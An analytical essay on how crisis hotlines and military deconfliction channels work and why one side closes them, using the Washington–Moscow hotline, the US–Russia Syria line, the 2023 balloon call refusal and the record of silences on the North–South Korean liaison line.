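# How crisis hotlines and deconfliction channels survive when one side can close them

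## What crisis and deconfliction channels are, and how one side controls them

Crisis and deconfliction channels are standing arrangements through which governments or armed forces tell each other about incidents and movements, so that an accident or a misread manoeuvre does not lead to war. They include phone lines, message links, staffed offices and duties to report. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the best-known example, the Washington–Moscow hotline, in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Many other pairs of states have since set up their own, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence. Most channels work only while both sides take part, so one side can often stop them alone.

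On Saturday 4 February 2023 a US fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, the South China Morning Post reported. Beijing declined, and the Pentagon made the refusal public the following Tuesday, according to CNN (2023). Two days later China's defence ministry said it had refused because Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to AP's *China says refused US call because atmosphere not 'proper'* (2023). Neither government reported a technical fault, and China's refusal was enough to prevent the call.

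### The kinds of channel and their uses

A hotline is a direct link that two governments reserve for urgent messages between leaders, ministries or military commands. It need not carry speech. The Washington–Moscow link began with teletype machines and has run on email since 2008. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes several uses for such a link. Before a war, one side can explain an accident or an unauthorised act so that the other does not answer it as an attack. Once fighting has begun, the two sides can tell each other which limits they mean to keep. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued in 1957 that enemies sometimes find such limits by watching each other's conduct, but that nobody should count on it. Leaders may also need the link to end a war that neither side intended. Later hotlines often connect foreign ministries, defence chiefs or directors of military operations, so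 that officials can settle a mishap before it reaches a head of state.

A deconfliction line has a narrower purpose. It connects forces operating in the same area to keep them from hitting each other or a third party that both have agreed to spare. The United States and Russia set one up in 2015 for their aircraft over Syria, where a US-led coalition was bombing the Islamic State and Russia was bombing in support of President Bashar al-Assad. The parties need not share an aim. Ash Carter, the US defence secretary when the line opened, later told researchers at the Carnegie Endowment that he had opposed cooperation with Russia in Syria because he did not want the United States to share political or moral responsibility for Russian conduct there.

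A notification is a message in an agreed form that reports an event or a planned activity and needs no negotiation. For example, a state about to launch a missile tells its rival in advance so that nobody mistakes the launch for an attack. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to handle these messages. TIME reported that the American center, in the State Department, has a direct line to the Russian armed forces. Its staff keep watch 24 hours a day and exchange messages with Russia and more than 50 other partners (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*).

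In a joint centre, staff from several parties work together on monitoring, inspections or incidents. William Ury, a scholar of negotiation, proposed a joint crisis-control centre for the two superpowers in 1985. Miller recounts that two years later they instead built two linked national offices, one in each capital. The host of a joint centre can refuse entry to the other party's staff, but with separate offices neither government has the other's staff to expel.

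### What one message needs

In September 2017 a small American team in Kuwait sent the Russian military a message about an operation in eastern Syria. Hamilton (2018), a US Army colonel and the team's first director, describes what happened to the message in *Russian and American De-Confliction Efforts in Syria*. The team consisted of a senior officer with expertise on Russia and four interpreters, and had a special phone line and a separate email channel to the Russian headquarters at Hmeymim, in Syria.

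The message was that the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish and Arab force that the United States trained and advised, had begun to clear the Islamic State from the east bank of the Euphrates. The Russians responded by pressing for a zone of exclusive operations on that bank, reaching to the Iraqi border. Russian and Syrian government forces then struck close to the SDF, and on 17 September they wounded ten of its fighters. The Americans stressed to the Russians that US and coalition advisers were embedded with the SDF and that they would protect their forces. Officers from the two sides met face to face that month and extended the dividing line down the river to the border. In October they drafted a detailed agreement and sent it to Moscow and Washington, but the capitals had still not approved it when the troops reached Iraq.

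An exchange over a crisis or deconfliction channel needs a working link, a person on duty, authority to reply, information worth sending, and a mandate or law that permits the contact. A government can withhold any of them.

The most obvious thing either side can control is the link, since it can disconnect its end, neglect repairs or never finish the installation. India and Pakistan agreed on a terrorism hotline after the 2008 Mumbai attacks, but Walker and Facini (2022), in *Atlas of Crisis Communications*, could not establish whether it ever came online. *To the Point of Failure* (2022), a follow-up study from the same publisher, the Institute for Security and Technology, attributes the failures of existing hotlines to politics as well as equipment.

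A channel also needs someone at the desk who understands the caller. The US air headquarters in Qatar, which ran the older line for aircraft over Syria, employed two native Russian speakers to do this, according to a Reuters report in Middle East Eye. A side can leave the desk empty or staff it with someone who does not know the other side's language. It can also easily use translation for deliberate delay, which means keeping a channel formally open while slowing it until it is of little use. The American notification office always transmits in English and leaves translation to the recipient, according to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* page, so the receiving government decides how soon its own officials can read a message.

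A government that wants to stall can keep a line open but staff it with low-ranking officers who may only take down messages and refer every question upward. On the Syrian air line, lower-ranking officers took the early calls, and by May 2017 generals from both countries were using it, according to RFE/RL's *U.S., Russian Generals Communicating More To Avoid Mishaps In Syria* (2017). Hamilton's colleagues could settle a line on a river, but their full draft needed approval from two capitals. Notifications are less exposed to this tactic because nobody handling them has to decide on a reply. On the American side, an agency drafts the text, staff review it, and the centre sends it within a time window set by the agency or the treaty. Watch officers who receive a foreign notification translate it and pass it on.

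Even a fast link with a senior officer at each end is of little use if the messages are empty or false. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, complained over the hotline that President Lyndon Johnson's news of an Israeli halt in Syria was "not borne out". Miller adds that a dishonest government could use a hotline to deceive, and notes that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, recalled sending a hotline message in 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

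A channel's legal basis can be its weakest part. Congress, in its defence authorisation act for 2017, barred the Pentagon from cooperating or coordinating with Russia in Syria, so Hamilton's team confined itself to avoiding accidents. Notifications rest on arms control treaties and security-building agreements, according to the State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* page. If a treaty lapses without a replacement, the duty to send notifications under it lapses too, even though the desks and cables remain. A government may also announce a suspension, as Moscow did with the Syrian air line in April 2017 after an American missile strike, according to AP.

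A message needs all five parts at once, so small weaknesses add up. If each part were available 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the message would get through about 77 percent of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). Real failures are seldom independent. One order from a defence ministry can empty the desk, withdraw the officers' authority, and silence every other line the ministry runs. A single event that stops several channels together is called a common-cause failure.

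### Who can close the channel

Closure means any act by which a party stops a channel: not answering, disconnecting, refusing entry, leaving, or letting a mandate lapse. The controlling side is the party that can do this without the other's agreement. Sometimes both can, and the practical question is then what each would lose if the channel closed.

Russia and the United States both had aircraft over Syria, so closing the line endangered pilots on both sides. Moscow's suspension did not last. Seven weeks later the Pentagon was reporting more contact between generals, and later in 2017 commanders were exchanging 10 to 12 calls a day, according to The New Arab's *US and Russia commanders exchange '10-12 calls' a day on Syria*. The shared danger is a plausible reason Russia returned quickly, though it also had demands it wanted to press.

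When one side values a channel less and would lose little by closing it, that side has control. Washington could have refused a call in February 2023, as Beijing did, but only Washington wanted one. Britain was in a similar position in November 2026, when its defence secretary, Wes Streeting, called for military-to-military channels with Moscow to lower the risk of miscalculation. Anews' *London, Moscow need new backchannel to prevent ‘miscalculation,’ says UK defense chief* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that London had already tried to restore contact with senior Russian defence officials and that Moscow had so far rebuffed it. The side with control may misjudge what it would lose. A British official told the Financial Times that miscalculation seemed a greater danger than deliberate escalation, and a miscalculation would hurt Russia too.

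In a third situation, one side owns something the other depends on, such as a satellite feed, the terminals, the building that houses a joint centre, or information. Only the state launching a missile knows the launch time in advance, for example, so a rival that relies on launch notices cannot produce them itself. The owner can stop supplying what it owns without refusing a call or breaking off relations. The dependent side can also leave, but that gives it no leverage because it loses what it needs.

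### How to measure durability

A durable channel keeps working when one party has a reason to stop it. Four measures make that testable.

| Measure | What to count | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls answered | Replies with content, divided by all calls and requests for calls | Daily test calls swell the total |
| Time to reply | Time from sending to a reply with content | A quick acknowledgement can hide a slow answer |
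| Days closed | Days on which a party had suspended, disconnected or abandoned the channel | Deliberate delay does not register as closure |
| Performance in the crisis it was built for | Whether messages passed both ways in time to affect decisions | Such crises are few |

If a line carries one call a day and the other side answers every day of the year except the five days after a shoot-down, the answer rate is 98.6 percent, but the line has failed at its purpose. Crisis calls should therefore be counted separately from routine traffic (tests, scheduled calls and ordinary notifications).

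How often a channel is used is a poor guide to how long it will last. The Syrian line carried more calls in two days than the roughly 18 uses RTÉ reports for the Washington–Moscow hotline during the entire Cold War. The hotline's designers meant it for emergencies, so rare use is not a sign of failure. RTÉ's figure must refer to occasions of use rather than individual messages, since Miller reports twenty hotline messages in the 1967 war alone.

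The fourth measure matters most and is the hardest to score. Nobody used the hotline in the weeks of rising tension before the 1967 war, but both leaders used it heavily during the war. It did nothing to prevent the war but may have helped keep the superpowers out of it, so its score depends on which of those jobs is being judged. The US–China leaders' hotline provides an easier case. According to Walker and Facini, it went unused when NATO forces accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A good record over only a few crises is also unreliable, because a line whose owner answers crisis calls only half the time, at random, has a one-in-eight chance of a perfect record after three crises.

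### Limits of the evidence

Few records of these channels are public. Walker and Facini worked only from public information and list several lines whose status they could not determine. Sources also disagree on basic facts. Miller dates the hotline between the Russian and Chinese leaders to 1998, while Walker and Facini give April 1996 in their text and 1988 in their list. They also include a leaders' hotline between India and China from 2010, which Miller describes as still pending because the two governments disagreed over the details. Simon and Simon, who study the messages that US and Soviet leaders exchanged, call the scholarly literature on hotlines scant and find that most of it describes hotlines or makes recommendations about them.

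Accounts of the balloon episode also differ, although both governments spoke about it within a week. *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic*, a commentary in The National Interest, describes phones ringing for hours in empty rooms. The Pentagon described a request that China declined, and Mo (2023), *China rejects US call for phone talks*, a report in the state-run China Daily, confirms it. Both versions would count as failures in a tally of calls answered, but they need different remedies, since more staff might help if the room was empty but would not help if officials had been ordered to refuse.

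Channels also look worse than they are because their failures tend to become public sooner than their successes. A government can announce within days that the other side refused to talk, as the Pentagon did, while a message that calmed a general may stay classified for decades. There is also a bias in the channels' favor, since many of the detailed accounts of success, including Hamilton's, come from people who ran the lines.

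It is hard to show that a hotline prevented a war, because no one can observe the same crisis without it. The 1967 confrontation eased at least partly because Israel had finished taking the Golan Heights and was ready to stop, and Miller judges that the hotline made matters worse at one critical moment. Hamilton credits deconfliction in Syria with preventing accidental escalation between the United States and Russia. But in February 2018 Syrian forces and Russian mercenaries attacked an SDF headquarters east of the Euphrates, and the American response killed dozens of them, perhaps hundreds. Fear of American firepower could explain Moscow's restraint as well as deconfliction calls could. There is firmer evidence on whether a channel stayed open, because suspensions, refusals and reopenings often leave dated public traces.

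## Why a side closes a channel it could keep open

Moscow suspended the air-safety hotline over Syria in 2017 to protest a missile strike, and Beijing refused the balloon call in 2023 because it objected to the atmosphere for talks. Each government gave up some safety for something it wanted more at that moment. Comparing what a government gains with the safety it loses shows when it will think closing or refusing to use a channel is worthwhile, and how the other side can change its mind.

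### The controlling side's comparison

The controlling side keeps a channel open if:

b + r > s

The loss a side expects the channel to spare it is b, which equals the chance of an incident × the share of incidents the channel defuses × the loss that side would suffer in one. The harm it would suffer from closing the channel is r, which includes reprisals, censure from other states and the loss of the channel's future use. The gain from closing is s, which may come from signalling anger or from leverage over the other side.

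Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a quiet year the chance of an incident is 2 percent, the channel defuses a quarter of incidents, and an incident would do the controlling side 1,000 units of harm. The benefit of keeping the channel open, b, is then 2% × 25% × 1,000 = 5. If the gain from closing it, s, is 8 and nobody punishes the closure, so that r is 0, the controlling side closes the channel. In a crisis, the chance of an incident rises to 10 percent and b rises to 25. But anger has also grown, and far more people notice who refuses a call. If s rises to 40 and r is still 0, the controlling side closes the channel when both sides need it.

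| Illustrative situation | b | r | s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 5 | 0 | 8 | Closes |
| Crisis | 25 | 0 | 40 | Closes |
| Quiet year, small penalty | 5 | 5 | 8 | Stays open |
| Crisis, same small penalty | 25 | 5 | 40 | Closes |
| Crisis, large penalty | 25 | 20 | 40 | Stays open |
| Crisis, narrower scope | 20 | 0 | 15 | Stays open |

To keep the channel open, the penalty r has to exceed s − b, which is 3 in the quiet year and 15 in the crisis. A penalty of 5 would therefore keep the channel open in quiet years but fail in a crisis, while a penalty of 20 would keep it open in both. If one side stops answering, the other could respond by no longer sending something the first side values, such as launch notices.

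Narrowing the scope lowers s instead. In the last row, the line only helps pilots keep their distance. It defuses a fifth of incidents, compared with a quarter for the general hotline, so b drops to 20. But suspending a technical line attracts less publicity, and if s drops to 15, the line survives without any penalty.

Only the controlling side's own losses count in b. The other side might also lose 1,000 units, and a neighbouring state even more, but the controlling side has no selfish reason to consider those losses unless someone penalises it for them through r.

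The comparison's weak point is that nobody can observe s, so an analyst can always suppose after a channel closes that s was large. Its useful claims are about direction. Other things equal, narrow channels and channels with a penalty for closing should last longer.

### Refusal as a signal

A government can refuse a call in minutes, at no expense, and start answering again a week later, which makes closing a channel a convenient way to show anger. Governments have long recalled ambassadors to show anger too, and recalls are better documented than unanswered calls. In *Silent Statecraft*, a bachelor's thesis, McCaffrey (2017) catalogued more than 1,000 recalls from 1794 to 2017 and judged that 53 percent were not meant to persuade the other government of anything. This group includes recalls prompted by violence, by the ambassador's own misconduct, or by a new head of state wanting a different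 envoy, but also recalls over insults. A government that publicly takes offence is surely sending a message, so the share of recalls meant as signals is probably higher than the remaining 47 percent.

Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London in December 1998 to protest against air strikes on Iraq. It had never before recalled one from the United States. But Moscow also wanted to protect its food aid and its dealings with the International Monetary Fund, and a presidential spokesman ruled out any talk of a rift. Jack Matlock, a former US ambassador to Moscow, said the recall was "just a gesture". Russia could protest this way with very little loss of safety because other channels stayed open, and American and Russian leaders went on exchanging letters and phone calls.

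The other side can dismiss a protest that involves no sacrifice or risk for the sender, as Matlock did. Silence on a crisis line carries more weight because it endangers both sides, including the silent one. Schelling described threats that leave something to chance, in which a government raises the risk of a disaster neither side wants and hopes the other gives way first. This is one reason to expect s to grow with the danger, as it does in the illustration.

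A side may also stay silent because its leaders have not yet decided how to respond. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), lower officials in China who deal directly with a foreign government expose themselves to charges of foreign influence, so they wait for the top leaders to settle on a response, which can take days. Until then, the officer on duty has to weigh the risk that answering might end their career, and a penalty aimed at the state does little to change that risk.

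### Why answering can look weak

Leaders sometimes stay silent because they fear how the other side would interpret an answer. The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro, in *The Costs of Conversation* (2019), argues that a government at war agrees to talk only once it thinks it has shown enough strength that the enemy won't take its willingness as weakness, and believes the enemy has little ability to escalate in response. In the comparison, a leader who expects an answer to invite an attack counts the avoided attack as part of s.

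Mastro tested this on China's decisions in the Korean War, China's and India's in their 1962 war, and North Vietnam's in the Vietnam War. The Vietnamese case, which Reiter, Parameswaran and colleagues (2019) discuss in *Book Review Roundtable*, shows how long a refusal can last. Between 1965 and 1968 the United States backed more than 2,000 attempts to open talks without preconditions, and Hanoi rebuffed all of them. On 30 January 1968 communist forces attacked 36 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals in the Tet Offensive. The offensive was a military disaster for them, but it shook American opinion. On 31 March President Johnson stopped the bombing above the twentieth parallel and announced that he would not run again. Three days later Hanoi agreed to talk.

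Mastro argues that Hanoi agreed to talk because Tet had proved its resilience and domestic politics now limited what Washington could do. Johnson's partial halt to the bombing could also explain the decision, since Hanoi had demanded a full halt as its condition for talks. The same speech made talking less risky for Hanoi and met part of its demand, so the timing cannot show which one mattered. Mastro also finds that before negotiations began, leaders' internal discussions were far more often about whether to talk than about what they might gain from talks. She concedes that historical cases cannot show how much each factor mattered.

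Dan Reiter, a political scientist and one of the reviewers, raises a more basic doubt, that nobody has shown that agreeing to talk conveys weakness. He suggests that the idea may be a kind of urban myth among leaders, and that historians and laboratory experiments could check. Whether the idea is true hardly matters for predicting closure, because a leader who believes it will refuse the call anyway, but it matters a lot for remedies, since practice might correct a false belief. Mastro recommends that the United States stay open to talks at every stage of a conflict, so that willingness to talk stops looking like a concession.

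All this concerns peace talks in wartime, and answering a hotline call is a much smaller step for a government. Mastro speculates that domestic politics matters more as a situation moves from war toward peace. If so, a defence minister who refuses a call after an air incident may be more worried about critics at home than about the caller.

The fear that talking helps the enemy has some statistical support. Eric Min, a political scientist, assembled data on 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, covering more than 1,700 battles and 189 periods of negotiation. In *Words of War* (2025), he compares the sixty days before and after each of 143 negotiation periods that failed to end a war. After talks failed, the fighting tended to shift in favour of the side that had been attacked, which had used the pause to mobilise. The shift was largest after the first failed round, and Min found no such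 shift when he ran the same test on randomly generated negotiation periods. The real shift was modest, about three-tenths of a typical standard deviation within a war, but it still gives an attacker who is winning some reason to refuse talks.

The same data suggest a limit on what r can achieve. Days with negotiations had 30 percent fewer battles, after allowing for ceasefires and for whether fighting was already dying down. The reduction was 43 percent when the warring sides had arranged the talks themselves, but 6 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, when outsiders had arranged them. Min (2020), in *Talking While Fighting*, also found that negotiations have been more frequent in wars since 1945 but predict a war's end far less well. McInerny (2025), in *Negotiation as a tool of war*, reports Min's explanation that international organisations and norms now press governments to talk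 whatever is happening on the battlefield, and some of those governments talk only to deflect blame or gain time to rearm. Similarly, censure or sanctions may make a government answer a crisis channel, but it could then deliberately delay.

### Selling the reopening

A side can also close a channel to start bargaining for a concession. In the illustrative crisis, the controlling side gains 40 by closing and gives up 25 in safety, so it comes out 15 ahead. Suppose the other side faces the same danger and also expects the channel to spare it 25. Any concession that the controlling side values at more than 15 and the other side values at less than 25 would leave both better off with the channel open. Russia bargained this way over the ship inspections that let Ukraine export its grain.

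If the other side paid 20 to reopen the channel, the controlling side can expect to collect 20 again in the next crisis. That raises its gain from closing to 60, and the penalty needed to deter it must now exceed 35, up from 15. Each payment therefore makes the next closure more likely. A government can avoid this by refusing to pay, but it then has to live with the danger while the channel is closed.

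When one side threatens to close a channel unless it gets concessions, the other side's ability to refuse depends on how much more it needs the channel. Suppose a government flies daily patrols near a rival's coast, while the rival flies none near the government's coast. The channel might spare the patrolling side 100 units of loss and the coastal side 5. The coastal side can demand large concessions, and the patrolling side cannot credibly threaten to close the channel in return, because it would lose twenty times as much. It has to threaten a penalty outside the channel, such as restricting trade or technology, or withholding a meeting that the coastal government wants.

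Washington has seldom penalized Beijing for closing a channel. Freeman and McFarland describe a pattern in which Beijing suspends contacts during a crisis and then negotiates new ones. The talks that produced the 1998 leaders' phone link followed the 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait, and a crisis communications working group followed the quarrels of 2020. New contacts are better than none, but if the other side reliably proposes a new channel, the side that closes one loses almost no future use, and r stays near zero.

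Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer*, believe that Beijing deliberately uses hotlines to signal resolve, assign blame and stall until it has the most leverage for negotiations. They cite the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military text, which tells officers to design the "way, channel, timing, and degree of information release". The passage also calls some transparency necessary, so it supports careful rationing of information more clearly than stalling. Other passages in the book recommend showing strength in a crisis and, if deterrence fails, fighting a small battle to prevent a larger war. A government planning to apply pressure this way would have good reason to delay a reassuring call.

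Freeman and McFarland suggest that the United States look for contacts that are less tempting to suspend. They point to the regular talks that the Eisenhower administration began with China in the 1950s, which the two governments quietly kept up without recognising each other. The meetings may have been little more than structured shouting matches, but few outsiders were watching, so walking out would have sent a weak signal. The talks continued even though Eisenhower, by some counts, threatened China with nuclear attack eight times.

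### What closing costs the side that closes

Governments tend to see breaking off contact as a way to isolate an opponent at little harm to themselves. Maller argues in *Diplomacy Derailed* (2010) that the United States loses information and influence when it cuts diplomatic ties, and that economic sanctions may work less well as a result. According to McCaffrey, Maller estimated that sanctions were 11 to 18 percent less likely to succeed politically when Washington also cut diplomatic ties, and that the drop was larger for more severe breaks. Washington presumably cuts ties most often with the governments least likely to give way, which would explain some of the drop even if the break itself did no harm.

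Sudan shows how closing a channel could harm the side that closes it. The United States closed its embassy in Khartoum in 1996 over the terrorist groups there, and also had economic sanctions in force. The Clinton administration then depended on information from third parties, which it distrusted. It could not easily tell how the sanctions were working or explain to Sudanese officials what would end them.

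Losses of this type belong in b, and a government is likely to underrate them because it notices them only after the break. Governments also tend to break contact when events are hardest to follow. *The Effect of Conflict on Diplomatic Representation* uses yearbook records from 1965 to 2013 and finds that other states cut their representation after a shock to a government's legitimacy. Some governments limit the damage by signalling disapproval without ending contact. Britain recalled its ambassador from Syria in 2012 but left the embassy open, and its foreign secretary, William Hague, called the embassy a source of information and a way to press the regime. McCaffrey still counts such a recall as a protest.

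### Schelling's case for talking

Schelling proposed the Washington–Moscow hotline in 1958, reasoning that enemies in a crisis still share an interest in avoiding the worst outcome. Finding limits through conduct alone, which he called tacit bargaining, works best when both sides would think of the same obvious limit, such as a river, a border or the difference between using nuclear weapons and not.

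Many useful limits are not obvious. Two navies might both accept that neither will come within twelve miles of a damaged ship until Thursday, but neither could guess those terms from the other's movements. If the most obvious stopping point involves much more violence, enemies who don't communicate may fight until they reach it, even though both would have settled for less. Talking lets them agree on an arbitrary limit before then.

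Schelling also described a reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Each side may consider striking because it suspects the other is about to, and its preparations make the other more suspicious. A credible reassurance can interrupt this cycle. Freeman and McFarland give an example from autumn 2020, when General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the defence telephone link to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not manufacture a crisis before the election. China, which had thought an American attack might be imminent, took the call. In the comparison, that fear made b large, and China had little to gain from refusing good news. When Austin rang in 2023, the US had already shot down the balloon, so a call could no longer prevent that and China lost little by refusing. Both outcomes match what the comparison would predict, though two calls cannot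 prove it right.

Schelling also saw an advantage in being unreachable. A party facing a threat does not always gain from good communications, because a threat it never receives cannot influence it. If a commander cannot be reached, the other side must decide whether to carry out its threat without knowing whether anyone heard it. His work therefore explains why both sides may want a hotline in general, and why one of them may leave it unanswered on a particular day.

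### Seatbelts for speeders

Chinese strategists commonly hold that crisis channels make crises more likely. They reason that a reliable way to smooth over collisions makes it safer, and therefore more attractive, for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast. It may also make these operations look legitimate, since rules for handling encounters imply that the encounters are normal. Freeman and McFarland take their title from a phrase that compares hotlines to seatbelts for speeders. By this reasoning, the solution is for the United States to scale back its operations. Morris and Marcrum find the same view in Chinese military writing, which attributes crises to American activity near China.

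Hu Bo, a scholar at Peking University, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced while the United States and China are not, and that the weaker side cannot risk being as open. His argument is somewhat persuasive, because a state that relies on secrecy to protect a smaller arsenal gives away more in any exchange of information.

Whether a channel leaves the coastal state worse off depends on how much it emboldens the other side. In the illustrative crisis, the chance of an incident is 10 percent. A channel that defuses a quarter of incidents cuts the chance of one getting out of hand to 7.5 percent if the patrols don't change. If bolder patrols raise the chance of an incident by a third, to 13.3 percent, the benefit disappears. If the channel defused half of all incidents, the chance of an incident would have to double to cancel the benefit. So the Chinese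 objection is strongest against channels that work badly. The coastal state also dislikes the patrols themselves, even uneventful ones, so in practice a smaller increase would be enough for it to object.

A proper test of whether hotlines embolden a side would compare the number of patrols and unsafe encounters before and after channels opened, and again during suspensions. Freeman and McFarland offer no such counts, and their evidence is what Chinese experts have written. A side may also take risks without a channel, as the United States did in 1950. Washington and Beijing had no formal relations, so China sent its warnings about Korea through the Indian diplomat Kavalam Panikkar. American officials doubted him, US forces crossed the 38th parallel, and China entered the war. This one case cannot show how much a hotline emboldens anyone.

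The Korean War also supports an argument for keeping a line open that rests on China's own interests. A state can use a direct line to send warnings as well as apologies, and the state whose border or coast is at issue has the most warnings to send. If Beijing had been able to get its warning to someone in Washington who believed it, China might have kept American forces away from its border without fighting them.

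Beijing's conduct also weakens the objection. A channel can embolden American commanders only if they expect it to work, and they have learned from Beijing's repeated refusals not to expect that. If confidence in the hotline drove the patrols, those refusals should already have discouraged them. Yet Freeman and McFarland see the two countries facing off increasingly across all military domains. American patrols presumably have other motives, such as gathering intelligence and reassuring allies, which do not depend on whether Beijing answers the hotline.

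The complaint about legitimacy is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on patrol numbers. Negotiators could partly address it with a clause stating that using the channel does not imply acceptance of the activity under discussion. Morris and Marcrum recommend nearly the opposite. They want Washington to treat crisis communication as part of deterrence and use it to signal American resolve. That might suit a government that doesn't expect the line to help, but it would also confirm the suspicion that makes Beijing reluctant to answer.

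Freeman and McFarland favour a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, for a text-only hotline that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A lower-level Chinese officer could then confirm receipt before the leadership had settled its position. Washington would know that its message had arrived, and Beijing would give up little leverage because it could still withhold its answer.

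## Lines, data feeds and equipment that one side owns

A side that owns the equipment behind a channel can stop it. The designers of the Washington–Moscow hotline tried to prevent this by dividing the equipment so that neither government supplied the whole link. The phone lines between North and South Korea also have a terminal at each end, yet North Korea has silenced them seven times since 2008. Ukraine is more exposed because it relies on other countries, above all the United States, for warnings of incoming ballistic missiles.

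### How Washington and Moscow divided the hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on 20 June 1963. Each side wrote in its own language, so each needed teleprinters that could print the other's. Under the annex, the Soviet Union gave the United States four sets of Russian-language equipment and received four English-language sets. Each delivery included tools, manuals and a year's supply of spare parts, and neither side paid for it. Once the machines had arrived, their supplier could not switch them off or take them back.

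Encryption was harder to share, because neither government wanted to reveal its own ciphers. They settled on a Norwegian machine that anyone could buy for about $1,000, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history on the Electrospaces website. It scrambled each message with a tape of random characters, and the recipient needed an identical tape to read it. Each side made the tapes for the messages it sent and delivered them through the embassies. A government that stopped delivering tapes would have lost the ability to send readable messages, but it could still have read the other side's. But deliveries depended on working embassies, so a break in diplomatic relations could have left the hotline without tapes once the existing supply ran out.

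The main circuit of the Washington-Moscow hotline was a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The Soviet Union paid the rent from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid from Washington to London, and they split the rent for the rest. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, carried the operators' own messages and took over when the cable failed.

The cable failed several times. A bulldozer driver cut it near Copenhagen, and a farmer in Finland ploughed through it. Glenn Nordin, who translated hotline messages from 1963 to 1966, confirmed the Finnish break in Vergun's *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians* (2013). He said it "caused us some concern" but that the link was soon working again. According to IEEE-USA InSight, the radio circuit and frequent testing kept the cuts from causing a crisis.

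Washington sends a test message every even hour and Moscow every odd hour. The texts avoid politics, and Nordin used passages from an American geography schoolbook. Each end expects to hear from the other every two hours, so it will notice a break within about that time. On a line that nobody tests, silence could mean that the line has failed or that the other side has nothing to say.

The Moscow-Washington hotline had its first real test in the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. A message from Kosygin reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. In *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, Simon and Simon (2017) count 20 messages during the war, of which 19 were between the two leaders and one was a relayed telegram from the US secretary of state to the Soviet foreign minister. The Soviet side started every exchange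 except the one about the *Liberty*, an American spy ship that Israel attacked on 8 June. Soviet messages averaged 99 words in Russian, and American ones averaged 167 words in English.

When Kosygin's first message arrived, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, learned that the hotline ended in the Pentagon, not at the White House as he had assumed. He had to order a connection between the two. Operators had sent about 33,000 hourly tests by then, but these showed only that the circuit worked, not that a message would reach the president.

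### From cables to satellites and software

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add two satellite circuits to their hotline. Under the *Annex to the Agreement*, the United States supplied one through Intelsat, a commercial system, and the Soviet Union supplied the other through its Molniya satellites. Each government ran at least one ground station on its own territory for the other's satellites, and neither paid the other. A government changing its satellite system had to tell the other early enough for it to adapt its ground station.

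The new satellite circuits entered service in January 1978. The governments then dropped the radio circuit and kept the cable as a backup. Each satellite system had its own weaknesses. The American ground station had to switch between four Molniya satellites every four hours. Harsh winters led the Soviets to build a second Intelsat station near Lviv. Bad weather at one station was unlikely to stop both circuits.

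This arrangement also made it harder to disguise a deliberate closure. If Washington had ended Soviet access to Intelsat, messages could still have travelled over the Molniya circuit. To stop those too, Washington would have had to shut down that circuit at its own station at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and it would have been hard to blame both failures on technical faults.

Later upgrades made the link faster but relied more on American equipment. In 1984 the two sides agreed to add fax machines, which could send maps and drawings. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the United States provided the fax machines, encryption devices and spare parts, and the Soviet Union paid for them. Washington also supplied the encryption keys for both ends until Moscow could make its own. The faxes proved reliable,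 and the operators switched off the teleprinters in 1988.

The email system in use since 2008 also has a chat program for the operators. Messages travel over two satellite links, with a fibre-optic cable as backup. The U.S. Army's *Maintaining the 'Hotline'* (2019) gives an availability requirement of 99.99 percent, which allows about 53 minutes of failure a year. It also reports that army engineers were writing software for both ends, starting with a new chat program. Russia would then rely on code written by a rival's army, whereas in 1963 both sides used a Norwegian machine. Washington has little reason to exploit this, because disabling the Russian end would cut off its own messages too.

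No public record shows either government disconnecting the hotline in more than sixty years. Its design only partly explains this, because both sides also feared a nuclear war and so had a strong reason to keep the link. The two Koreas also have their own terminals, but one side has often seen more to gain from silence.

### The lines between North and South Korea

More than 40 lines connect the two Koreas, most of them through the border village of Panmunjom. They serve liaison officers, the two militaries, and air and sea traffic. The liaison officers normally speak at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. The North can close a line simply by not answering the phone.

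| North Korea stops answering | What it followed | Calls resume |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | South Korea's backing for a UN resolution on the North's human rights record | August 2009 |
| May 2010 | South Korean sanctions over the sinking of the warship *Cheonan* | January 2011 |
| March 2013 | UN sanctions over a nuclear test, and US–South Korean exercises | June 2013 |
| February 2016 | South Korea's closure of the joint industrial complex at Kaesong | January 2018 |
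| June 2020 | Leaflets that activists in the South sent over the border | July 2021 |
| August 2021 | US–South Korean exercises | October 2021 |
| April 2023 | US–South Korean exercises, amid the North's own weapons tests | Still silent in November 2026 |

The dates are for the main liaison line, and some military lines took longer to return. The liaison line was silent for about 101 of the 216 months from November 2008 to November 2026, nearly half the time.

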